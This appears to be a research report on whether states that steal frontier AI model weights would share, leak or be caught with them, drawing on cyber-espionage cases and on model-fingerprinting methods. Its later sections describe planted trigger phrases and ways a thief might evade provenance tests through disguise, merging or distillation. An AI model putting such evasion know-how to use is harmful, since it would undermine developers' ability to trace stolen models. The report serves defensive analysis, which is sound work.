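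This evidence is limited, though, because security companies mostly study computers that hackers have broken into. They can see that two groups used the same program but rarely how the second group got it. The second group might have received it from the first, bought it from the same supplier, or stolen it. The two groups may even be the same people, because group names are only labels that researchers give to attacks that look alike.

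### Tools that many Chinese groups use

PlugX is a backdoor, a program that lets a hacker control someone else's computer remotely. Groups linked to China have used it since about 2008, and so many have it that finding it on a computer reveals little about who broke in. *ShadowPad*, Hsieh and Chen's 2021 analysis for the security company SentinelOne, describes the backdoor of that name, which succeeded PlugX in 2015. Only a limited set of users could get ShadowPad, whereas PlugX was openly for sale.

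Hsieh and Chen investigated whether those users shared ShadowPad freely or bought it. They found that the program users run to control infected computers had a fixed list of plugins, or add-on functions. Users could neither extend the list nor choose which plugins went into each copy. A tool designed for collaboration would probably have allowed both. Most of the hundred or so copies they studied had fewer than nine plugins, enough to install the backdoor and stay in contact with it but not much else. This suggests that the seller charged separately for the rest. The suspected author had also been selling hacking software since the early 2000s.

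According to ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), only the Winnti group had the ShadowPad malware until the end of 2019, and at least five more groups had it by March 2021. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) counts more than thirteen groups. Secureworks' *ShadowPad Malware Analysis* links ShadowPad users to both the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, and the Chinese army, so the tool spread between at least two state organizations.

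The idea that a common supplier equips Chinese hackers goes back to *Supply Chain Analysis*, a November 2013 report by the security company FireEye. It connected 11 campaigns that had seemed unrelated and suggested that a "quartermaster" was supplying the hackers. SecurityWeek reported that FireEye had collected 110 malicious programs, 47 of them signed with the same six digital certificates, and had found a tool for producing new variants.

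Independent development can't explain the shared certificates, because signing a program with a certificate requires its secret key. But a single organisation running all 11 campaigns would have left the same traces. *FireEye report reveals possible malware "Cyber Arms Dealer"* (Alsop, 2013) reported that FireEye itself attributed the planning to "one or more" groups. In an article reproduced by Vulners, Kurt Baumgartner of the security company Kaspersky suggested that people might also move between groups.

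Recorded Future later found that three supposedly separate groups were probably teams inside one company, i-Soon. Some of the apparent sharing between groups was therefore probably one firm using its own tools, and the number of organisations with ShadowPad may be lower than thirteen.

### The Exchange flaws

In early 2021, hackers used four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program, to take over servers around the world. ESET's dates give a rough idea of how quickly the attack spread.

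| Date in 2021 | Who was using the flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 January | First known attacks, by a group Microsoft calls Hafnium |
| 28 February | Tick |
| 1 March | LuckyMouse, Calypso and an unidentified group |
| 2 March | Winnti, a few hours before Microsoft released its fix |
| 3 to 5 March | Tonto Team, Mikroceen and others, including a cryptocurrency-mining operation |

According to ESET, the groups that attacked before 2 March could not have learned how to exploit the flaw by studying the fix, as hackers often do, because there was no fix yet.

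Independent discovery is also very unlikely. Suppose the five groups that joined before the fix had each found the flaws alone and begun attacking on a random day between 3 January and 2 March. The chance that all five would begin in the last three days is (3/59)⁵, or about one in three million.

But they might have had the attack for some time and started using it when they heard that a fix was coming. Unit 42 notes that on 27 February Microsoft told the researchers who had reported the flaws that the fix was almost ready, and that suspicious activity rose the same day. In that case, the attack had spread before news of the fix did at the end of February. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* mentions three clusters of attacks that FireEye had traced back to January, which may or may not belong to groups on ESET's list.

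ESET couldn't tell how the attack had spread, and warned that some groups might have taken over backdoors left by others. One possible source was Microsoft's early-warning programme, through which the company had sent sample attack code to security firms on 23 February so that they could prepare. Microsoft later investigated whether one of those firms had leaked it. If one had, Hafnium may have kept the attack to itself for eight weeks and never shared it. The case is therefore only weak evidence that a valuable tool's first owner gave it away, though it strongly supports the view that such a tool can spread quickly among Chinese groups.

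### The i-Soon leak

In February 2024 somebody posted more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) notes that the files did not include the stolen data itself, but many listed what i-Soon had accessed in each break-in. The leaked contracts, price lists and staff chats gave outsiders their best view yet of how stolen data moves through a state. US charges against eight i-Soon employees and two police officers, announced in March 2025, added more detail but remain allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* lists all ten as still at large.

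i-Soon sorted its customers into the police, state security, the military and private companies, according to BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a study by Germany's domestic intelligence service. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, prosecutors allege that the company worked with at least 43 bureaus of the police and state security ministries, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The bureaus sometimes operate independently of one another. i-Soon therefore had to win them over city by city, as The New York Times reported. Prices were modest.

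| What i-Soon offered | Price |
|---|---|
| Access to the private website of Vietnam's traffic police | Under $15,000 |
| Data from Vietnam's economy ministry | $55,000 |
| One hacked email inbox | About $10,000 to $75,000 |
| Software for disinformation and for hacking accounts on X | $100,000 |
| Personal information behind social media accounts | $278,000 |

The inbox prices come from the indictment and the economy ministry's from The Record; The New York Times reported the others.

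Some customers told i-Soon what to steal, but in other cases the company broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. Kang and Soo report in *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company, a sordid culture* that i-Soon searched for databases it thought police would buy, such as Vietnamese traffic data for the border province of Yunnan and data on exiled Tibetans for the regional government in Tibet.

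Prosecutors describe a similar case in the United States, in which i-Soon broke into the email server of a large religious organisation and gained access to about 200 inboxes. It then tried to sell that access to both ministries, and at least one customer became interested and gave it further directions. i-Soon also broke into a New York newspaper critical of the Chinese government, and later used the stolen records to sell police a list of internet addresses in China from which people had visited the newspaper's site.

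A contractor that stole model weights without an order would therefore have dozens of possible customers inside its own country. Many of them, such as local police bureaus, wouldn't need exclusive access. The state might still keep the weights out of foreign hands, but there could be many copies within the country.

The prices are a poor guide to what model weights would sell for. Local police have small budgets, and a central ministry would probably pay far more than $278,000 for a frontier model. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne told Dark Reading that the prices were an interesting indicator of the market's maturity. The prices may also reflect doubts about the data's quality. Kang and Soo found that clients were often unhappy with i-Soon's data, which made it hard for the company to collect payment, and that most officials couldn't check contractors' claims.

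i-Soon's finances are also relevant to whether a contractor would sell only to approved customers. The company lost money, fell behind on payments and paid most staff on two of its technical teams no more than 9,000 yuan (about $1,270) a month. Its chief executive called himself a patriot in public but wrote privately, "If you don't make money, being famous is useless." A contractor in that position would be strongly tempted to find a second buyer for a frontier model it held.

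i-Soon sold tools as well as data. BfV counted 22 products, at prices from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan, or up to about €103,000. Recorded Future thinks they very likely included ShadowPad, because screenshots in an i-Soon manual match the backdoor's known settings and show the address of a server that controlled ShadowPad infections in 2019. The manual also shows a version of Winnti, a second backdoor that several Chinese groups use. This is much better evidence for the quartermaster idea than FireEye had, because it comes from the seller's files and not from victims' computers.

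### Data that left the state system

The US charges and sanctions of March 2025 also covered two freelancers with ties to i-Soon, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* describes Zhou as a data broker who had sold stolen data and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. In 2020 Zhou appeared to be working from a list of wanted information that almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence, and in early 2021 he arranged the sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor.

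The most important detail for stolen weights is the allegation in the FBI's wanted notice *Yin Kecheng* that the two men sold data to customers "only some of whom" had connections to the Chinese government and military. If this is true, the same people supplied both the state and outsiders. The other customers are not publicly known and might have been ordinary Chinese companies, criminals or foreigners.

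Zhou also allegedly used i-Soon, which mostly supplied government agencies, to sell data that Yin had stolen. A file sold this way could pass from the thief to a broker, then to a company and then to a ministry, and each could keep a copy. No comparable trade in the OPM, Anthem, Equifax or Marriott data has come to light, perhaps because the state controlled those operations more closely or because they drew more attention.

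Another Chinese security company, Knownsec, suffered a leak in November 2025. Press reports listed 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road data among its holdings, the same size as a Taiwanese road database in i-Soon's files. One firm may have sold the data to the other, or both may have bought it from the same supplier. But the leaker or the journalists may have mixed up the two collections, so the match is only weak evidence that contractors trade stolen data with each other.

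### Sharing between services

The best recent evidence of cooperation between Russian groups comes from a September 2025 ESET report on Gamaredon and Turla, which Western governments link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Gamaredon breaks into many Ukrainian computers, often crudely, while Turla is careful and selective. In February 2025, ESET researchers saw Gamaredon's tools restart Turla's Kazuar backdoor on a Ukrainian computer, and later that year Gamaredon's tools installed Kazuar on other machines. Accidental overlap is very unlikely, since one group's tools were running the other's. Gamaredon seems to have given Turla access to victims, but there is no sign that Turla shared Kazuar's code.

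In October 2025 Trend Micro researchers described a similar arrangement in China, which they called "Premier Pass". A group called Earth Estries appeared to let another, Earth Naga, use networks that Earth Estries had already broken into. The researchers distinguished this from cases where two groups merely turn up on the same victim's computers. They were less sure why Earth Estries and Earth Naga cooperated.

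A weaker Russian case involves the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, which the US government blamed on Russia's foreign intelligence service. Rapid7 (2021) reported that Kaspersky had found similarities between the malware used in that attack and Kazuar. The attackers might have received code from Turla, hired one of its programmers, bought from the same supplier or copied its ideas to mislead investigators, and these similarities alone aren't enough to establish which.

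### Sharing across borders

Transfers between countries are much harder to document. In 2025 the security company Gen found malware associated with North Korea's Lazarus group on a server it had also linked to the Russian group Gamaredon. This could be the first sign of Russian and North Korean hackers working together, but the server might have been a rented machine or a relay that both had used. Russia and Iran signed an agreement on information security in 2021, but that is not evidence that either country handed over its best hacking tools. The press has also reported that Russia offered Iran surveillance technology. A Russian group has used Iranian tools, but British and American agencies concluded that it had stolen them.

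Microsoft described a more convincing case in 2022. It had moderate confidence that a Lebanese group, which it called Polonium, was coordinating with Iran's intelligence ministry in attacks on Israeli organisations. An Iranian group had earlier compromised some of the same victims, and Microsoft thought the ministry might have given Polonium access to their networks. As in the Russian and Chinese cases, the stronger party seems to have shared access to victims and kept control of its tools.

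The clearest examples of countries sharing hacking tools come from the United States and its allies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe Warriorpride, a hacking platform that the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence services could all use and extend with plugins. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, is widely believed to be a joint American and Israeli project, though neither government has officially admitted it. According to *The New York Times* journalist David Sanger, some American officials blamed Stuxnet's escape onto the internet on an Israeli change to the code. If so, one partner's change caused both countries to lose control of the tool.

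Governments can share powerful hacking tools when they trust each other enough. The five English-speaking services had cooperated for decades before they built Warriorpride, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have no alliance as close. But outsiders know about Warriorpride mainly because an insider leaked the documents. Nobody has leaked similar papers from the top of the Russian or Chinese services, so the lack of evidence that those countries share tools is only moderate evidence that they don't.

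### Criminal partners and moonlighting officers

Some states also have criminals do part of their hacking, which gives the criminals access they can use for themselves. In 2017 US prosecutors accused two FSB officers of hiring the criminal hacker Alexsey Belan to break into Yahoo. They alleged that while Belan helped the FSB read its targets' emails, he also searched users' accounts for gift card and credit card numbers and used stolen contact lists for a spam business. The officers had protected Belan from arrest, so they could probably have stopped him, but they may have regarded the side business as part of his pay.

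The New York Times reported that some Chinese contractors have used malware to extort money from companies while working for China's spy agency. Hsieh and Chen describe a subgroup of Winnti that used ShadowPad for both espionage and profit. The people behind it worked at Chengdu 404, a contractor that also did business with i-Soon. Prosecutors who charged some of them in 2020 quoted one as believing that his ties to the Ministry of State Security would protect him "unless something very big happens". Selling a stolen frontier model might well count as something very big, so there is reason to expect contractors to be more careful with weights than with ordinary data.

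More recently, Trend Micro found intrusions involving ShadowPad against 21 companies in 15 countries. In some, the attackers also deployed a previously unknown type of ransomware. An intelligence officer or contractor might have been earning extra money with a tool from work. The ransomware could also have been meant to disguise espionage, or an outside criminal might have got hold of ShadowPad.

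In August 2024 the FBI and other US agencies described hackers who stole information for the Iranian government and also sold network access to ransomware gangs for a share of the ransom. The agencies thought the government had probably not authorised the ransomware work, and the hackers worried that the government was watching their cryptocurrency payments. A state that gave such hackers a copy of stolen weights could easily lose control of it without deciding to share it.

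### How long the best tools stay exclusive

The two tools with the clearest dates spread at very different speeds. Only one group may have had the Exchange attack for eight weeks, before it reached at least five more in three days. ESET estimates that only one group had ShadowPad for about four years, although Recorded Future thinks several groups had it from 2015. These dates come from detected attacks, so each tool may have spread earlier.

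Some owners seem to hold back their most valuable tools. In an article reproduced by BreachExchange, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne says ShadowPad is sold through a "tiered system" in which the seller decides who gets which functions. Groups that couldn't get or afford certain plugins wrote their own equivalents. One of the earliest users, who may have helped to develop ShadowPad, had a special version. Baumgartner observed that some groups guard their custom components but share a lot of other material.

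It is less clear how widely the Chinese state shares software flaws. Since 2021, companies operating in China have had to report any flaw they find within 48 hours, and all the relevant security agencies can use the databases of these reports, according to BfV. The police ministry also gave some contractors sample attacks for flaws still unknown to the software's makers. But i-Soon's executives had to discuss how to obtain these samples, so evidently not every contractor received them automatically. A stolen model would probably start out the same way, with the security agencies sharing it among themselves and a small contractor having to ask for it.

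The Exchange attack was extremely valuable in January 2021, yet it spread before Microsoft fixed the flaws. But by the end of February the fix was only days away, so an owner who knew this would have lost very little by sharing the attack. If states shared ageing weights in the same way, later holders would mostly get models that were no longer very dangerous by the standards of the time.

The record makes sharing look more common than it is. Researchers identify sharing when the same program turns up in attacks by different groups, so they don't count tools that one service keeps to itself. The bias is strongest for the best tools, which their owners use rarely and against few targets. It should affect sharing within a country and across borders about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why researchers have found so much more sharing among Chinese groups than between China and its partners.

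## Whether a thief can keep its own copy from leaking

A state that steals a model can leak the weights without meaning to. To get much use out of the model, it has to store the weights, move them to machines that can run them, and let engineers adapt the model for soldiers, spies and favoured companies. Each step creates more copies or gives more people access to them. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with their hacking tools, and some of the most capable agencies have had theirs leak.

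### How the risk grows with each holder

Suppose that every holder has the same small chance per year, *h*, of losing control of its copy, whether through a public leak or a quiet theft by a rival. This is the leak hazard. The chance that one holder still has control after *t* years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. If *k* holders fail independently of one another, these chances multiply, so the chance of at least one leak is

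> 1 − e^(−kht)

With a hazard of 0.05, or about 5 percent a year, one holder has a 10 percent chance of a leak within two years. The chance that at least one of five holders has a leak in that time is 39 percent.

| Holders | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| 20 | 63% | 86% | 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the hazard for stolen weights. If a hundred people had access and each had a one in 2,000 chance of leaking the file in a given year, the holder's hazard would be about 0.05 a year.

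Real holders are not equally careful. If five holders each have an annual hazard of 0.05, the chance of a leak within two years is 39 percent. If one of them has a hazard of 0.5 instead, the chance rises to 75 percent. A state that shares a model should therefore worry more about its most careless partner than about the number of partners.

The holders' failures may also be connected. If all five rely on one contractor to run the model, and the contractor is the only real weakness, the chance of a leak is closer to 10 percent than to 39, but a break-in at the contractor would expose every copy at once.

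The hazard can also change over time. If it rises from 0.05 in the first year to 0.15 in the second, as more staff get access, five holders have a 63 percent chance of a leak over the two years, compared with 39 percent if it stays at 0.05. It could instead fall as the model ages and fewer people want it.

### The CIA and Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a large collection of internal CIA files about its hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped write such tools, leaked the files. He had copied them in spring 2016 after a long quarrel with colleagues and managers, and prosecutors argued that he wanted revenge. A jury convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

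An internal CIA review, parts of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, blamed the agency's own security practices. Staff shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, and users had indefinite access to old data. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The reviewers thought that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept them secret, the agency might still not have known.

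We can very roughly estimate the yearly risk of a leak from cases like this. Between 2011 and 2025, the CIA and the NSA each lost one large collection of tools that later became public, the NSA's through the Shadow Brokers. Two losses in 30 agency-years is about 0.07 a year per agency. This may be too high because we chose these two agencies because they had leaks, or too low because it leaves out any theft that the thief kept secret.

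### Tools that rivals captured

Other services have probably lost tools without an insider's help. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that others have linked to China's Ministry of State Security, had used a version of an American tool since at least March 2016. The Shadow Brokers did not publish that tool until April 2017, so Buckeye must have got it another way. Symantec thought the group had most likely watched an American attack and rebuilt the tool from the network traffic. It considered theft from a poorly secured American server, or a leak by an insider, less likely.

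Buckeye seems to have stopped operating in mid-2017, but Symantec found somebody still using its version of the tool in September 2018. Buckeye's members may have continued under another name or passed the tool to another group.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, described a similar case in February 2021. A Chinese group known as APT31 had a tool that could take full control of a Windows computer. The researchers called it Jian and concluded that it was a copy of an American tool from 2013. APT31 had apparently made the copy in 2014 and used it from 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin had reported the flaw, so APT31 may have used the copy against a target in the United States.

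The Russian theft of Iranian hacking tools is perhaps closer to a second theft of weights. In October 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, the Russian group that later worked with Gamaredon in Ukraine, had broken into the systems of an Iranian hacking group. Turla took the Iranians' tools and some records of their operations, and used their access to victims, mostly in the Middle East. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly didn't know. Turla did this even though Russia and Iran were on fairly good terms at the time.

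### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and a few of its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight of the company's tools, or parts of them, and sold them to a broker in Russia.

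According to Kim Zetter's article *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, on her website Zero Day, Williams first wrote to the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell one tool for about $240,000. He signed a separate contract for each tool. The broker would pay once it had checked that the code worked, and more later if it kept working. One contract, from December 2023, was worth $2 million, and the contracts together promised him more than $4 million.

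Prosecutors said that Williams earned over $2.25 million at Trenchant during those years, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, so poverty doesn't explain the thefts. His lawyer blamed stress and exhaustion, and said that Williams had chosen the tools he thought "least likely to create harm". Trenchant had better defences than most companies. It kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had legitimate access to everything on it.

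The company learned from the FBI in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the person conducting the company's inquiry. As a result of the inquiry, the company dismissed one of his subordinates. Williams signed his last contract in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft, and confessed in August.

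In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company.

The tools spread beyond the Russian broker. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) cites a court document in which Williams admitted recognising code he had sold to the Russians being used by a broker in South Korea. He still sold the Russians at least one more tool after that.

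On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury identified the Russian broker as Operation Zero and sanctioned it. The Treasury said the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). It did not name the user. One of the firm's sanctioned associates is a suspected member of the ransomware gang Trickbot, but that doesn't prove that Trickbot got the tools.

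### Coruna's journey from spies to criminals

A week after the sentencing, Google published an account of an unusually powerful kit for hacking iPhones. Its makers seem to have called it Coruna. The kit combined 23 exploits, which are pieces of code that each take advantage of a software flaw. Together they worked against every version of the iPhone's software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

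Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that three different groups used the kit within a year. In February 2025, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only certain iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency websites to attack visitors from any country and search their phones for the keys to cryptocurrency accounts.

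The kit became less secret as it spread. The researchers caught only parts of it from the first user. The criminals were so careless that they once put a test version online with the makers' internal names for the exploits still in it, and Google collected the whole kit.

Google said it was unclear how Coruna had moved from one user to the next, but thought the pattern suggested an active market for second-hand exploits. Even the first user may have bought the kit second-hand. In February 2025 this user exploited a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, so the kit was already out of date for anyone who had updated their phone.

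iVerify, a mobile security company that had been following the same kit, concluded in *Coruna Exploit* (2026) that a state had almost certainly built it, very likely the United States, and that somebody had then leaked or stolen it. Google noticed that the makers had written their notes in native English, which fits that view but doesn't prove it. Kaspersky (2026) compared the code with Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023, and was confident that the same author had written both sets of exploits that attack the core of the phone's operating system.

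The kit kept spreading after it became public. The CyberWire, citing CyberScoop, reported at least 42,000 compromised devices. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that by November 2026, criminals using Coruna or a second leaked kit, DarkSword, accounted for about 75 percent of the spyware infections iVerify detected. iVerify sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in alarming people, but other researchers have also seen criminals use the kits widely. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, describe a group that spread the kits through online advertisements aimed at people in more than 47 countries.

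### Whether Coruna came from Trenchant

These two stories could be connected, with Williams selling Coruna to Operation Zero, which passed it to Russian spies and then to criminals. The dates fit, since Williams was selling tools throughout the period when Coruna must have left its makers. Trenchant works for the government that iVerify thinks built the kit. The $2 million contract matched a price that Operation Zero had advertised in a notice about phone exploits, so at least one of the stolen tools was probably for phones.

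But this evidence is circumstantial. As Zero Day notes, prosecutors have never revealed whether the eight tools attacked iPhones, Android phones, browsers or something else. The earliest user that Google identified was a surveillance company's customer, with no known connection to Operation Zero. Kaspersky's finding connects Coruna to an earlier campaign's author, but doesn't show how the kit leaked. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention Coruna, though this means little because it predates Google's account.

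The link is therefore plausible but unproven, and it matters less than it might seem for predicting what would happen to stolen weights. If the two cases are connected, one insider was enough to start a chain that ended with criminals attacking ordinary people's phones. If they are not, closely guarded tools leaked twice independently within a few years, which would suggest a higher risk of leaks.

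### How weights differ from hacking tools

A hacking tool can leak whenever somebody uses it, because it has to run on the target's computer or send data across the target's network. Buckeye and APT31 probably got their American tools this way, and Google certainly collected Coruna this way. A state can use stolen weights without exposing them like this. Its analysts can send requests to a server in a guarded building, and even if they use the answers to attack a foreign network, the victim sees the attack but not the model used in planning it.

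Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a company can keep its weights together on secured servers, but can't put the know-how behind them all in one place because it is in people's heads, messages and notes. They also think an organisation might need a government's help to reach the highest levels of protection. A state that steals weights has that help from the start. So the danger to weights is probably lower than the cases of capture in use suggest, at least while the thief keeps them in one or two places.

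The Schulte and Williams cases are much more relevant. Neither man needed his employer to use a tool carelessly. Both had passed government vetting and had access to the files through their jobs, and in both cases the owner took a year or more to notice. An engineer in a thief's data centre could do the same with weights. Turla's theft from the Iranians would have worked just as well against a server holding weights.

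In other ways weights are harder to guard than hacking tools. Few people outside governments and criminal gangs want an iPhone exploit, but almost any company, laboratory or army could use a frontier model, so an insider would have more possible buyers. Rival governments would try to break in, including the developer's own, which would want to know whether its adversary had the weights.

A model also has many more users than an exploit. The state could serve them all from a single site, but a busy model may need more machines than one site has, and officials may not want to depend on one building that could be bombed or lose power. Each additional data centre needs its own copy of the weights and its own administrators. Military units may also want a model that works without a connection, on a ship or at a forward base. An enemy that captured such equipment might get the weights with it,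 as China once got hold of an American Sidewinder missile.

### How well China might protect a stolen model

Very little is public about the security of Chinese data centres, so most of the evidence comes from companies and government offices that made security mistakes. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access one of DeepSeek's databases, which held more than a million lines of records, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz told it about the problem. The database did not contain weights, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models anyway, but a state would be taking a risk if it kept a secret model at a company this careless with its users' data.

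The government's own record is mixed. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what seemed to be a Shanghai police database with records on about a billion people, for ten bitcoins, then worth around $200,000. Part of the system had been accessible from the internet for over a year. In September 2025 somebody published more than 500 gigabytes of code and internal documents from Geedge Networks, a company that helps build internet censorship systems. The state contractor i-Soon also had a leak in 2024. An intelligence service might give organisations like these a copy of stolen weights.

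Chinese AI companies may also have had less practice than American ones at guarding weights, because many of them publish their best models. Some are now beginning to keep their strongest models private. In mid-2026, Chinese officials discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence, so they evidently thought the existing deterrents were too weak.

The best evidence that a thief can keep its copy from leaking comes from the four databases that Chinese hackers allegedly took from the US personnel agency, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott. The time since each theft became public adds up to roughly 40 years, and no leak of any of the databases has been confirmed. If each had an independent hazard of 0.05 a year, the chance of no leak in that time would be only about 14 percent. The most careful parts of the Chinese state may therefore keep the risk below 5 percent a year. But a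 rival service could have copied the databases quietly, as Turla copied the Iranians' tools, and nobody outside would know.

Those databases were also easier to protect than a frontier model would be, because far fewer people needed them. A ministry could probably keep a spare, offline copy of stolen weights just as safe. Copies in use would be at greater risk, especially any the ministry gives to the army or to companies like DeepSeek and i-Soon.

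## Whether the thief would be identified and made to pay

The belief that a state would neither share nor publish stolen weights depends heavily on what would happen if it were caught. For the thief to face serious consequences, the developer has to recognise the model, investigators have to work out who took it, and a government has to impose a penalty. Developers can now recognise their models fairly well, at least when they can examine the files. It is much less certain that anyone would identify the thief or punish it severely.

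### Comparing the files

If a thief publishes the weights, the developer can compare them directly with its own. A language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each respond to certain patterns in text. Training starts from random numbers, so the 500th unit in one model and the 500th unit in another respond to unrelated patterns.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this fact. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether units in the same position tend to pair up. Most still do if one model is a modified copy of the other, whereas the pairing is random if the models are unrelated.

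Researchers tried several tests of whether two models are related on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the copies had been trained further on 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that miqu, the leaked Mistral model, came from Meta's Llama 2. Someone who deliberately disguises a copy can defeat these tests, so the researchers designed another, which still detected a copy after they had retrained individual layers from scratch.

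Many such methods now exist, and some are much better than others. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models derived from seven originals. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) uses LeaFBench to compare its own method, MDIR, with four others.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of related models found, allowing 1% false alarms |
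|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1 percent, a developer searching the internet for its model would get about 100 false matches if it checked 10,000 unrelated models. It would need much stronger evidence before accusing a government.

### Questioning a running service

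A thief that rents out the model, or hosts it for an ally, doesn't have to show anyone the files. The developer can then only send the model questions and study its answers.

A developer can plant a secret trigger phrase in a model before any theft, to help identify stolen copies later. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) presents a way to generate the necessary weight changes from a text description. But a trigger is awkward as public proof, because the developer has to reveal the phrase to convince outsiders, and the thief can then block it.

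Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a signature that developers don't have to plant. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model could favour the later examples only by chance. The test therefore measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the developer's training examples, and checks whether it rises with the example's place in the training order.

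The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models whose originals had 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. A developer using this test wouldn't have to keep the method secret, but anyone checking the result would need to see some of the developer's training data.

A related test works on text alone, and in some experiments it needed only a few hundred tokens. This could be useful if a foreign government wrote propaganda with a stolen model. But if the developer were already selling access to the model, the text would prove very little, since the government might have bought access. The evidence would be much stronger for a model the developer had never released.

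All of these methods require the developer to get hold of the weights, the service or its output. An intelligence agency that runs the model in a guarded building gives outsiders nothing to test.

### What survives changes to the model

Storing the weights less precisely, as in the leaked version of miqu, does little to hide a model's origin. *FPEdit* (2025), another method for planting triggers, reports that its triggers almost always survive this compression. Most of the models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* also kept their triggers through fine-tuning.

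Heavy further training makes some methods less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older measures of similarity fell clearly on some fine-tuned models, while its own measure stayed close to 1, the maximum. Adding random noise to the weights seems to be a poor way to disguise a model. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights' typical size to part of a small Llama model, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.1 to 26.0 percent, about what guessing would give. Their measure of how well the altered model matched the original was still at 99.2 percent of its maximum.

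Merging, which blends the weights of two models, is a more serious problem for planted triggers. In *FPEdit*, fewer triggers survived as the unmarked model's share of the merge increased. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) separated related from unrelated models perfectly in its own test, but lists merging, larger models and deliberate evasion among the topics that still need study.

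Distillation copies no weights, so comparing weights cannot detect it. *modelDNA* (2026) calls it invisible to such methods "by construction". Similar answers are also weak evidence that one model was derived from another, since Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

Most of these figures come from tests in which nobody tried hard to hide a model's origin. *Stemma* (2026), for example, assumes that the operator of the suspect service hasn't adapted it to avoid detection. A criminal who uploads the file unchanged will almost certainly reveal whose model it is. A capable state that spent months disguising a copy might create real doubt about its origin, though the work would delay publication and the model would become more outdated in the meantime.

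### Huawei, Alibaba and a disputed resemblance

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch. Nobody alleged a break-in, because Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) made the accusation. It measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of a model, for four kinds of matrix, and compared the resulting curves between models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, whereas most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so the gap is less striking than it first looks. The method also reduces each layer's matrix to a single number, which discards most of the information in the weights.

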